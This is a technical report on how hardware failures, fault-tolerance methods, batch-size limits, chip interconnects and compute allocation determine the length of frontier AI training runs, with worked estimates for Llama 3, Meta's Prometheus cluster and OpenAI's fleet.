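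Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. To measure the effects on training, they injected such errors into 7,664 complete training runs. Models withstood rare errors well, but in some circuits and number formats even a moderate error rate ruined the training. The runs took about 11,500 hours in total, an average of an hour and a half each, so we can infer little from them about how errors accumulate over months in a very large model.

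Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Tyagi and colleagues cite Google's estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini training. The two rates are close, though Meta's count includes only the cases its engineers noticed.

Six interruptions in 54 days waste little time if the engineers notice them quickly. The run must go back to a checkpoint from before the error, so it loses more time the longer the error goes unnoticed. With one error every nine days, the run loses about 0.5% of its time if each goes unnoticed for an hour, and 11% if each goes unnoticed for a day. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that this delay has essentially no effect on the best interval between saves as long as errors are rare. However, the developer must keep older checkpoints,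 since the latest ones may already contain the error.

### From lost time to run length

A run's total length is its length without interruptions divided by its goodput, so a run with 85% goodput takes 1/0.85, or about 1.18, times as long. The hypothetical run from the first section needed 87 days of training at 40% utilisation. At 85% goodput it would take 102 days.

Failures can still determine whether adding chips is worthwhile. In the table above, 100,000 GPUs do the work of about 55,000 that never fail, and 200,000 do the work of about 70,000. Doubling the cluster would therefore shorten the run by only about a fifth, unless the developer also made restarts faster.

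For the runs on record, though, failures explain only a small part of the length. Llama 3.1's largest model took about 78 days to train, of which Meta lost fewer than eight, so a cluster with no failures would still have needed about 70. Even OPT-175B, whose cluster was idle for perhaps two fifths of the time or more, needed over a month of pure training. Failures alone would stretch one week of training into three months only if goodput fell to about 8%.

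## How to keep a run going when hardware fails

At Llama 3's rate of interruptions per GPU, a synchronous run on 100,000 GPUs would lose roughly 30% of its time to ten-minute restarts alone. A developer can shorten each stop, keep spare GPUs ready, or change the training software so that one fault no longer stops every GPU. The last option saves the most time on very large clusters, but it also changes how the model learns.

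### Finding the fault and restarting

The least ambitious remedy keeps training synchronous and shortens each stop. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built a system called ByteRobust that routinely detects and recovers from faults. ByteDance reported 97% effective training time, roughly what this report calls goodput, over a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, so the job lost less than three days. If the cluster failed about as often as the one that trained Llama 3, it stopped roughly every five hours and lost about nine minutes each time.

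When a run stops, finding the faulty machine can take up much of the downtime. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool Meta uses to find it. Every 5 to 20 seconds, the tool collects records of which GPUs have joined each data exchange. When the job hangs, it traces which exchanges are waiting for which others until it reaches the one blocking the rest, then does the same for the GPUs inside that exchange. The analysis takes under five seconds. Meta's engineers tested the tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Those test jobs used only hundreds of GPUs each, though Meta also runs the tool on jobs with 32,000 or more.

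Replacing a failed server can take longer than finding it. If the job releases all its GPUs and requests a new set from Meta's internal cloud, the wait can reach five minutes. Keeping a few machines on standby removes most of that wait.

With these methods, a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95–97% of its time on effective training. At that rate, the hypothetical run from the first section would take 90 to 92 days, compared with 87 days without failures.

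People still had to investigate silent data corruption. Numerical errors caused 37 of the job's 678 recorded interruptions, and engineers traced all 37 to seven machines in investigations that took hours to days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values. Meta now runs the same short piece of training several times on a suspect machine, with all randomness removed, and looks for results that differ.

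Faster restarts are no longer enough somewhere above this size. Opening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The first update after a restart took several minutes, compared with the normal 20 seconds. A full restart on 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, even after Meta had put a lot of work into shortening it. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size, so they conclude that only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would be useful. This is slightly pessimistic because random failures sometimes happen during a restart. The direct calculation from the previous section, with a checkpoint every four minutes, gives about 51%. Either way, the run would take about twice as long as it would without failures.

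### Spare GPUs inside the rack

In Nvidia's recent systems, 72 GPUs share links fast enough for software to treat them almost as one large chip. This makes training faster, but a failed GPU can put the other 71 out of use until someone repairs it. Meta uses 64 of the 72 GPUs and keeps the other eight powered and idle as hot spares. When a GPU fails, the job still stops and goes back to a checkpoint, but it can restart in the same rack without waiting for a repair.

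The obvious cost is that one GPU in nine does no training. Slides by Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, give Meta's calculation of whether this is worthwhile. They modelled a cluster of about 74,000 GPUs with a 24-hour repair time, a minute to detect each fault and six minutes to restart:

| | No spares inside racks | Eight spares per rack of 72 |
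|---|---|---|
| Whole racks kept in reserve | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Share of all GPU time spent on productive work | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| Speed gained from the spares' unused power | none | 3.4% |
| Output, as an equivalent number of GPUs | 59,821 | 61,134 |

Spare GPUs inside racks replace most of the spare racks, and the productive share of GPU time hardly changes. The design is about 2% better only because idle GPUs draw little power, which lets the working ones use more of the rack's supply and run faster. Without that gain, it would be about 1% worse.

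These figures come from a model. A separate simulation by the same team agreed with the model to within 1%, but it used the same assumptions about failures, so it tested only the mathematics. Keeping spares inside each rack would make less sense if Meta could repair machines in much less than a day.

A damaged rack can also keep running with fewer GPUs. Normally each GPU in a rack holds an equal slice of every layer. *Nonuniform tensor parallelism* makes the slices unequal so that the working GPUs share the failed GPU's part. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) reports that, in simulations, a job using this method needed 16 spare racks to train without pausing, compared with 90 for a job that retired a whole copy of the model whenever any of its GPUs failed. A version that also gives damaged racks extra power needed no spares and lost less than 1% of its speed, but it relies on racks with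 enough spare power and cooling.

### Dropping one copy of the model

The copies of the model in a synchronous job depend on each other only when they pool their results, so when a GPU fails, the other copies could in principle continue without the damaged one. Salpekar and colleagues designed Meta's system for doing this, fault-tolerant HSDP (hybrid-shared data parallelism), for 100,000 GPUs.

Each copy of the model runs on several thousand GPUs in one building or one zone of a building. When a GPU fails, its copy leaves the job, and the others continue with slightly less data per update. The failed copy restarts and fetches the current parameters directly from GPUs in the healthy copies, which takes tens of seconds. By then the others have nearly finished another update, so the returning copy would be one update behind. To avoid this, Meta's engineers have it contribute zeros to the next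 exchange of results and receive the same total adjustment as the other copies. Because it started from the same parameters and applies the same change, it ends the update identical to them.

The standard library for exchanging data between GPUs needs a fixed list of GPUs when it starts, so removing a failed one means restarting them all. Salpekar and colleagues wrote a replacement in which CPUs control which GPUs take part, and the GPUs only move the data.

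On 98,000 GPUs, the stall after a failure fell from ten minutes to three, and the calculated effective training time rose from 44% to 80%. At those rates, a run that needs 87 days without failures would take 109 days instead of 198.

The gain from fault-tolerant HSDP depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. One failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs is one per 30,000 GPU-hours. The 32,000-GPU job in the same paper had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or one per 83,000 GPU-hours with eight GPUs in a server. At that lower rate, a 100,000-GPU run would fail only every 50 minutes, and ordinary ten-minute restarts would already keep it training about 80% of the time. Fault-tolerant HSDP would raise that to perhaps 94%, which is useful but no longer decisive. New machines and longer network paths between buildings could both explain a higher failure rate on the bigger cluster.

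The batch shrinks whenever a copy is missing, so the amount of data per update varies. Meta's engineers found that this caused some extra variation during training but no significant loss of quality at the end, and that adjusting the size of the parameter updates smoothed out the variation. They tested this on 256 GPUs and extrapolated, so the result is weak evidence for a run on 100,000.

For still higher failure rates, a developer can have several groups of GPUs compute the same results, so that nothing is lost when one group fails. *SPARe* (2026) describes such a scheme for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. In simulations with very frequent failures, a job that relied on checkpoints alone completed only a few updates in the time the other methods needed to finish training. *SPARe* kept training running more than 90% of the time, but it computed everything two to three times. This at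 least doubles the run length, so the scheme would make sense only where remedies that use less compute had failed.

### Loosely coupled groups

In fault-tolerant HSDP, the copies still combine their results at every update, and each failure still causes a short stall. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes the need to synchronize at every update. It divides the cluster into groups, called learners, and each learner trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many updates without waiting for the others.

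A central program, the syncer, keeps a shared version of the model. It collects the groups' changes one piece of the model at a time, while they keep training. For each piece:

1. The syncer waits until a minimum number of groups have reported, then allows a short grace period for others.
2. It averages the changes, giving more weight to groups that processed more data.
3. It updates the shared version and sends the new piece back, and each group overwrites its own.

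A group that has broken down is simply absent from the average. When it returns, it receives the current pieces and continues.

Google's researchers simulated the effect on goodput for clusters far larger than any they used. They assumed that each chip fails once a year and that a group needs tens of seconds to reorganise after a failure.

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
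|---|---|---|---|
| One group that cannot continue without its failed chips | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One group that continues on the remaining chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| Four groups | 96% | 89% | 73% |
| Sixteen groups | 99% | 96% | 86% |

They draw a rule of thumb from these results. A system of $M$ groups has about the same goodput as a single group with $M$ times fewer chips:

$$\text{goodput}(M, N) \approx \text{goodput}(1, N/M)$$

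In the table, one group on 150,000 chips reaches 88%, four groups on 600,000 reach 89%, and sixteen groups on 2.4 million reach 86%. The percentages stay close because a failure now stops only one group, and a group of $N/M$ chips fails as often as a separate cluster of that size would.

The simulation's rate of one failure per chip per year, or one per 8,760 chip-hours, is nearly six times the rate of Llama 3's interruptions. But its reorganisations take tens of seconds, much less than Meta's ten-minute restart. A developer with slower recovery would have lower goodput throughout, though the rule of thumb should still roughly hold.

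The simulation does not measure how well the model learns. Every completed update adds to goodput, even if the model learns less from it because the groups have drifted apart. To test this, Google's researchers trained real models on about a thousand chips, and reduced the amount of data per update whenever the simulated cluster lost chips. The models performed about as well as normally trained ones on text and image tasks. A much larger run might still need more updates to reach the same quality. On 150,000 chips, using eight groups instead of one raises goodput only from 88% to 98%, so needing even 10% more updates would cancel most of the gain. On 2.4 million chips, eight groups have twice the goodput of one, so the method would still be much faster.

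### Meta's Prometheus cluster

Prometheus, a Meta cluster in New Albany, Ohio, combines several of these remedies. It already has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Meta used it to train its Muse Wonder models. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026), Meta's own account, reports goodput of more than 85% in pretraining and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. Those runs averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, and later changes, including firmware fixes, have raised that figure above 54,000.

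Interruptions were far more frequent at first. ServerNews, a Russian trade site relaying a report by The Register, gives about 1,000 a day for every 8,000 GPUs at the start and about 11 a year later, a 99% drop. At the first rate, a single job on 8,000 GPUs would stop every 86 seconds and could never complete a ten-minute restart, so that figure probably adds up interruptions over many small jobs.

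One cause was the fast links inside the racks. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, a German report, counts 5,184 of them in each set of 72 GPUs. According to ServerNews, a small drop in signal quality was enough to make links reset repeatedly. Meta's engineers responded by stress-testing the links before the machines went into service and monitoring them continuously.

Meta's interruption figures do not agree with one another. The conversion is

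$$\text{GPU-hours per interruption} = \frac{8{,}000 \times 24}{\text{interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs}}$$

| Figure | Interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Early operation | 1,000 | 190 |
| After the 99% cut | 11 | 17,000 |
| Muse Wonder runs | 4.1 | 47,000 |
| After later fixes | 3.6 | 54,000 |
| Meta's targets | 2 | 96,000 |

ServerNews gives the last target as both two interruptions a day and 100,000 GPU-hours, and the two match. Meta therefore appears to use the measures interchangeably, which would leave the gap between 11 a day and 47,000 GPU-hours unexplained. Whether the eight spares count as GPUs changes the result by only a ninth, too little to explain a gap of 2.7 times. More likely, the 11 a day either predates the Muse Wonder runs or covers every job on the cluster, including experiments that crash because of their own faults. The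 47,000 GPU-hours is the better figure for a long training run because Lee and colleagues give it for the Muse Wonder runs themselves.

Meta's goodput figures almost certainly leave out the spare GPUs. If they counted all 72 GPUs in a rack, goodput could not exceed 64/72, or 89%, but Lee and colleagues report more than 90% for reinforcement learning. The 85% figure for pretraining fits either definition, since 85% of 72 GPUs is 96% of 64, but Meta presumably defined goodput the same way for both. This reasoning would fail if Meta ran reinforcement learning without spares, which is possible because the GPUs that generate attempts depend less on one another.

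Quirk and colleagues do count idle spares as a loss, and get 68.5% for a similar design. By their definition, Prometheus's 85% becomes at most about 76% if Meta achieved little more than it claims. Anyone estimating run length from the number of installed GPUs should use 76%, because 85% would make the estimate 11% too short, or somewhat less if the working GPUs run faster on the spares' power.

### Whether recovery or hardware improved

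Llama 3 was interrupted about once every 50,000 GPU-hours in 2024, and Prometheus once every 47,000 two years later. This suggests that hardware has not become more reliable and that any gains have come from better recovery, though the records support only part of that.

| Run | GPUs | GPU-hours per interruption | Goodput | Time lost per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | 50,000 | over 90% | under 19 minutes (under 17 if planned stops count too) |
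| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | about 32,000 | 83,000 | 95–97% | 5–8 minutes |
| Muse Wonder pretraining | not published | 47,000 | over 85% | under 17 minutes on 25,000 GPUs, or under 4 on 100,000 |

Between Llama 3 and the 32,000-GPU job, interruptions became about 40% less frequent per GPU, and the time lost to each fell by half or more, on a cluster twice the size. The runs are comparable because Meta ran both and both lists cover unexpected interruptions. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits fell from the most common cause to the fourth after Meta fixed specific failures and removed bad GPUs sooner. Memory faults became the most common cause.

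Muse Wonder is harder to compare, partly because the size of the run is unknown. Prometheus is large enough that the run probably used more than about 23,000 GPUs, in which case each interruption wasted less time than Llama 3's upper limit. Meta may also have changed what it counts as an interruption. ServerNews reports that when part of Prometheus fails, only one copy of the model drops out, and the others repeat the current update and continue. If Meta doesn't count these events, the hardware fails more often than once in 47,000 GPU-hours. If it does, many of the interruptions stopped only a fraction of the cluster.

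Not every interruption is a hardware failure. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* called all 419 of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions failures, but hardware caused about 78% of them, the same share as in the 32,000-GPU job. Undated slides by Rabinovitsj, in *Resilient AI*, put Meta's hardware share at 55.4%. Counting only hardware faults, Llama 3 had one per 65,000 GPU-hours. Prometheus would have had one per 60,000 GPU-hours if hardware caused 78% of its interruptions, and one per 85,000 if it caused 55.4%, so its hardware could be slightly less reliable than Llama 3's or about 30% more reliable.

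Prometheus's GPUs fail about as often as the H100s that trained Llama 3, but they have more than twice the rated speed, so at similar utilisation they do more than twice as much training between interruptions. New designs also tend to fail more often at first. According to Rabinovitsj's slides, Meta was an early adopter and saw more early failures. The 32,000-GPU job, which ran on mature H100s, had the best record of the three.

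Meta plans to extend Prometheus to about a million GPUs. Even if Meta met its target of one interruption per 100,000 GPU-hours, a single job on all of them would be interrupted every six minutes, which is less time than Meta needs to restart 100,000 GPUs. If the cluster were divided into 16 loosely coupled groups, each group would be interrupted only about every hour and a half.

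## How to choose the number of chips

Under the run-length identity, a run on ten times as many chips should take a tenth of the time and use the same number of chip-hours. The invented 96-day run on 20,000 chips would take less than ten days on 200,000. Developers stop well short of such an increase because they may not have the chips, and the training may not divide into that many parallel parts. Slow links can also leave the extra chips idle, and the rest of the company needs the same machines.

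### Clusters arrive in stages

The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since xAI launched Colossus 1 in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that pace, the owner of the largest site would wait 23 months for one with ten times the capacity, far longer than the training run it hoped to shorten.

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its capacity over time in electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts that power into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

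| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 1.9 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 1.1 kW |

Power tripled each year, while computing capacity roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more computation per watt. Even at that rate, capacity took about 20 months to grow tenfold. The last chip figure is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The totals cover many sites and all of OpenAI's uses for its chips.

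OpenAI could grow this fast partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. It expects the leading labs' growth to depend more directly on total chip production once they hold most of that compute.

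Supplying and cooling hundreds of megawatts on one site is hard, which limits how much of a cluster fits in one place. Meta's planned size for its Prometheus cluster rose from about 1 gigawatt to more than 3 within two years, and part of the cluster was running by July 2026, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026). Because of the power and cooling limits, Meta spread the cluster over 27 data centres on six campuses, five within 6 km of each other and the sixth 75 to 80 km away.

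Meta joins these buildings with an extra layer of network switches, which it calls backend aggregation. This connection has much less bandwidth than the network inside a building. Meta says the machines below this layer can typically send 4.5 times as much traffic as the links into it can carry. If every GPU sent data through this layer at once, each would get less than a quarter of its normal speed.

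Distance also adds delay. Kan and colleagues put it at 1 to 10 microseconds within one network region and at least 500 microseconds between sites 100 km apart, which is how long light takes to travel through the fibre. They conclude that Meta can pretrain synchronously within one region and spread reinforcement learning across the world.

The delay matters most if a single copy of the model is split across two sites. A delay of 500 microseconds at every layer would raise the hard minimum for Llama 3's run from five hours to three and a half days. If each copy stays on one site, only the pooled results have to cross between sites, once per update, and 500 microseconds is negligible in an update that takes six seconds. The lower bandwidth between sites is then a more serious obstacle than the delay.

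Chips arrive in stages, so a developer may want to start training before all of them are installed. That requires a checkpoint that can restart on a different number of chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes open training software that saves each piece of the model with its position in the whole, rather than with the GPU that held it, so a run can resume on a different layout of GPUs. If the hypothetical developer doubled its 20,000 chips on day 48, the second half of the work would take 24 days and the whole run 72, provided that utilisation and goodput stayed the same.

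### Updates come one after another

Because updates cannot overlap, a run can be no shorter than its updates laid end to end:

$$\text{run length} = \frac{D}{b} \times t$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens, $b$ the number of tokens in a batch and $t$ the time per update. The floor is this product at the shortest time per update the available chips can achieve. Extra chips can shorten the run in two ways. They can run more copies of the model in parallel on a larger batch, which reduces the number of updates, or they can share the work of each copy, which reduces the time per update.

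The number of updates is partly a choice. According to *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), two models in the Japanese LLM-jp-4 family trained on the same 6.3 trillion tokens in the first phase of pretraining. The smaller model took 3 million updates, and the larger, with batches twice as large, took 1.5 million.

Larger batches eventually stop helping. A batch gives a noisy estimate of the direction in which to move the parameters, and averaging over more tokens reduces the noise. Once the estimate is good enough, more tokens add little. Sam McCandlish and colleagues named this turning point the critical batch size in 2018. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* gives their approximation for the progress made by one update:

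$$\text{progress} = \frac{\text{greatest possible progress}}{1 + b_{\text{crit}}/b}$$

The number of updates needed is therefore proportional to $1 + b_{\text{crit}}/b$. The number of tokens needed is the number of updates times the batch size, so it is proportional to $1 + b/b_{\text{crit}}$.

| Batch, relative to the critical size | Updates needed, relative to the minimum | Tokens needed, relative to the minimum |
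|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times | 1.1 | 11 |

Suppose a developer uses ten times as many chips to process batches ten times as large, so that each update takes as long as before. If the original batch was a tenth of the critical size, the run becomes 5.5 times shorter and uses 1.8 times as many tokens. If it was already at the critical size, the run becomes only 45% shorter and uses 5.5 times as many tokens.

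McCandlish and colleagues measured the noise in the estimates to find the critical size, and OpenAI used the method in its report on GPT-3. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, object that the method assumes a simpler rule for adjusting parameters than language-model developers use. They tested batch sizes directly by continuing training from saved checkpoints of OLMo, a family of open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained for 2 billion tokens at a range of batch sizes and looked for the largest that did not make the result noticeably worse. Over the course of training, the critical size rose quickly from near zero and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The noise method underestimated it by several orders of magnitude.

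This pattern suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them as training goes on. Merrill and colleagues did this with the smaller model and reached a slightly better result than the original run while using 43% fewer updates. This approach also suits a cluster that grows during the run, since the later chips arrive when training can use larger batches.

How far the critical batch size rises for frontier runs is uncertain. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) found, in models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, that it depends mainly on the amount of training data and much less on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their fitted formula as $22.91 \times D^{0.47}$ tokens, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3's 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula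 gives 36 million tokens, more than twice the largest batch Meta used.

A newer approach asks which batch size gives the best model for a fixed number of tokens. McCandlish's model has an awkward answer to that question, because smaller batches always need fewer tokens and the best batch would be a single example. Experiments with the usual training methods show otherwise. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, instead fits the model's final error, or loss, with separate terms for the number of parameters $N$, the batch size $b$ and the number of updates $K$:

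$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{b^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{K^{\gamma}}$$

With the number of tokens $D$ fixed, a larger batch lowers the third term and raises the fourth, so an intermediate size is best. According to the law fitted to 246 training results, the best batch size is $0.667 \times D^{0.566}$ tokens. The best number of updates therefore grows only as $D^{0.434}$, so training on ten times as many tokens takes 2.7 times as many updates. However, Schaipp's fit implies that a large enough model could reach almost zero error, which is impossible for natural language.

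For Llama 3's token count, Schaipp's formula gives 20 million tokens per batch, or about 800,000 updates. A formula he takes from DeepSeek's earlier work gives 103 million tokens per batch, or about 150,000 updates. The floor therefore also differs by a factor of about five.

### A worked floor

The calculation is easy to follow for Lucie-7B, a small French model. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports that it trained on 3.1 trillion tokens in 753,851 updates, using about 500,000 GPU-hours on 512 H100s. That works out to about 41 days, or 4.7 seconds per update. For nearly all of the run, each batch held 1,024 documents of 4,096 tokens. These were split among 32 copies of the model, so each copy processed 32 documents on 16 GPUs.

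The plateau that Merrill and colleagues measured, partly on a model of the same size, would allow batches four times as large. With four times the GPUs, each update would still take 4.7 seconds, but the run would need only 185,000 updates and take ten days.

Beyond that point, extra GPUs can only make each update faster. Lucie's developers divided the layers of each copy into four stages, which work like an assembly line. The later stages are idle until the first document reaches them, and the earlier stages are idle after the last document has passed through them. In the simplest schedule, with $m$ documents going through one after another, the GPUs are idle for $3/(3+m)$ of the time.

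| GPUs | Documents per copy in each update | Idle share | Run length | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (actual batch) | 32 | 9% | 41 days | 21,000 |
| 2,048 (batch four times as large) | 32 | 9% | 10 days | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 4 | 43% | 2.0 days | 33,000 |
| 65,536 | 1 | 75% | 1.1 days | 75,000 |

The last fourfold increase in GPUs would save less than a day. A better schedule could recover much of the idle time, at least while each copy has seven or more documents to work on. On the other hand, the table assumes that the links between GPUs never slow the work, which is unrealistic for the larger clusters.

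*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a much larger run, with 45 trillion tokens in batches of 100.6 million, or about 447,000 updates. The run would take 26 days at five seconds per update and five days at one second.

### Links between chips

Dividing each copy of a model among more chips leaves less arithmetic for each chip and increases the data they must exchange. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* estimates that once link capacity is the bottleneck, utilisation falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Ten times the GPUs would then do 4.6 to 5.6 times the work in the same time. If delay were the bottleneck instead, adding GPUs would not shorten the run.

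In the same model, with batches of 4 million tokens, links start to reduce utilisation in a three-month dense run at about 10²⁸ FLOP. This threshold rises with the square of the training time, so for a nine-day run it is about 10²⁶ FLOP, still more than Llama 3's 3.8 × 10²⁵. It also rises with the square of the batch size, and DeepSeek now uses batches 25 times as large. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but they give little reason to think that data movement alone forces today's runs to last months.

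Mixture-of-experts models are harder to divide because a token's experts are on different GPUs. At every layer with experts, the software must send the token's data to them and collect the results, then do the same in the backward pass. Few of the parameters are active on each token, so the GPUs have little arithmetic to do while the data is moving. Inside one of NVIDIA's racks of 72 GPUs, each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others. Between racks, it can exchange only about 0.1 terabytes a second, so developers try to keep a token's experts in the same rack.

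Inactive experts also slow training. The GPU time spent storing, synchronising and updating parameters depends on the total number of parameters, however few a token uses. In Tao and colleagues' early tests, training slowed as they added experts, although the useful work per token barely changed. They reduced this extra time by keeping each part of the model on the same GPU throughout an update and moving only the tokens. With their new software, 512 of Nvidia's B300 chips trained a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, each chip performing 858 trillion useful operations per second.

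NVIDIA reports 1,648 trillion per GPU on DeepSeek-V3, using 256 chips of the same generation. The gap between this and Tao and colleagues' figure comes partly from the model and partly from the machines, since Tao and colleagues had fast links among only eight GPUs at a time. NVIDIA's figure also comes from a benchmark it tuned for its own hardware. Beam's developers got about 470 trillion at full pace in a real run.

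The two teams disagree on how much time software can save by running communication during computation. Tao and colleagues found that overlapping the two could slow the computation by more than it saved. NVIDIA reports almost complete overlap on its 72-GPU racks, with an overall gain of 8%.

Adding more copies of a mixture-of-experts model is easier than splitting each copy across more GPUs. When NVIDIA went from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, each GPU kept 98.5% of its speed. But keeping more copies fully occupied requires larger batches, and the critical batch size limits how large batches can usefully be.

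### Why a two-minute benchmark is not a two-minute run

NVIDIA also reports that 8,192 GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes and Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes. These times come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality target, and do not cover a full training run.

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do all of it in the benchmark's 2.02 minutes, each of the 8,192 GPUs would have to run about 2,000 times as fast as NVIDIA's record for that model, so the benchmark covers something like a two-thousandth of DeepSeek's training. For Llama, the speed would have to be about 6,600 times as high.

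At the record benchmark speed, with no failures, 8,192 GPUs would need 2.8 days to process DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek took about 54 days on 2,048 older GPUs. A developer with a large modern cluster could repeat a leading 2024 run in about a week if it came anywhere near the benchmark speed.

### Experiments and customers

Before a final run, which produces the released model, a frontier laboratory also uses its chips to test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared the cost of final runs with all spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies.

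| Company | Period of R&D spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The figures for the two Chinese companies use spending disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The cost of the final runs is an estimate in all three cases. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain.

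These are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the operations, because experiments use chips less efficiently. If OpenAI's other R&D ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs' 9.6% of spending would buy about 18% of the operations.

Serving customers takes another large part of the fleet. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving in 2024, according to reports that Epoch AI collected. By 2025, Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between R&D and serving. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* recommends a roughly even split on theoretical grounds, if a developer can get the same performance either by training a better model or by using more compute each time the model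 runs.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2027 the leading company will give 35% of its compute to experiments, 20% to generating training data, and about 20% to training runs. That would be a much larger share than OpenAI's in 2024, but it is a scenario, not a measurement.

The invented run uses 46 million GPU-hours whether it takes 20,000 chips for 96 days or 200,000 for ten, so it takes the same total chip time from experiments either way. But the short run takes that time all at once. Researchers would have to wait ten days for results, and the company can't interrupt service to its customers. Some of the 200,000 chips would also be in a different building from the rest. A long run on a fixed part of the fleet lets other work continue, which is a reason for long runs that the identity leaves out.

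### Buying and renting

A developer that rents chips pays by the chip-hour, so at $2 per GPU-hour the invented run costs $92 million on either number of chips. Renting therefore favours a short run on many chips. A developer that buys its chips needs ten times the capital for the ten-day version, and needs other work for 200,000 chips from day eleven, so buying favours a long run on fewer chips.

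This advantage shrinks when a developer rents on long contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A developer that commits money in advance pays for the chips whether or not it is training, so it has the same reason as an owner to keep them busy all year.

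In 2026, developers also began to rent large blocks of chips from one another. SpaceX rents out GPUs that Musk's companies bought to train their own models. The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business* puts the deals at $1.25 billion a month with Anthropic and $920 million a month with Google. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume for older chips, Anthropic's payment would rent the equivalent of 570,000 to 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceX's AI division was using about 615,000 in total at the end of 2025, so SpaceX has either added many GPUs since or charges more than Denain and Wu assume.

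A market in blocks of this size would let a laboratory rent chips for a single run, if the owner could take them back or rent them out again soon afterwards. If Meta sold its capacity long-term with no right to reclaim it, Kan and colleagues would see that as a sign that it was becoming less determined to catch up with the leaders.

### Which limit binds at a frontier laboratory

OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 gives a rough test. Suppose OpenAI wanted to train a model with ten times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, or 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in 447,000 updates, the same number as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table assumes 989 trillion operations per second for each H100-equivalent, 40% utilisation and 85% goodput.

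| Chips given to the run | H100-equivalents | Run length | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the fleet | 87,000 | 150 days | 29 seconds |
| All R&D chips (half the fleet) | 870,000 | 15 days | 2.9 seconds |
| The whole fleet | 1,743,000 | 7.5 days | 1.4 seconds |

The first row shows what OpenAI's final runs would get if they still used about a tenth of R&D compute and ran all year. A developer that trained for only half the year could give the run twice as many chips and finish it in 75 days.

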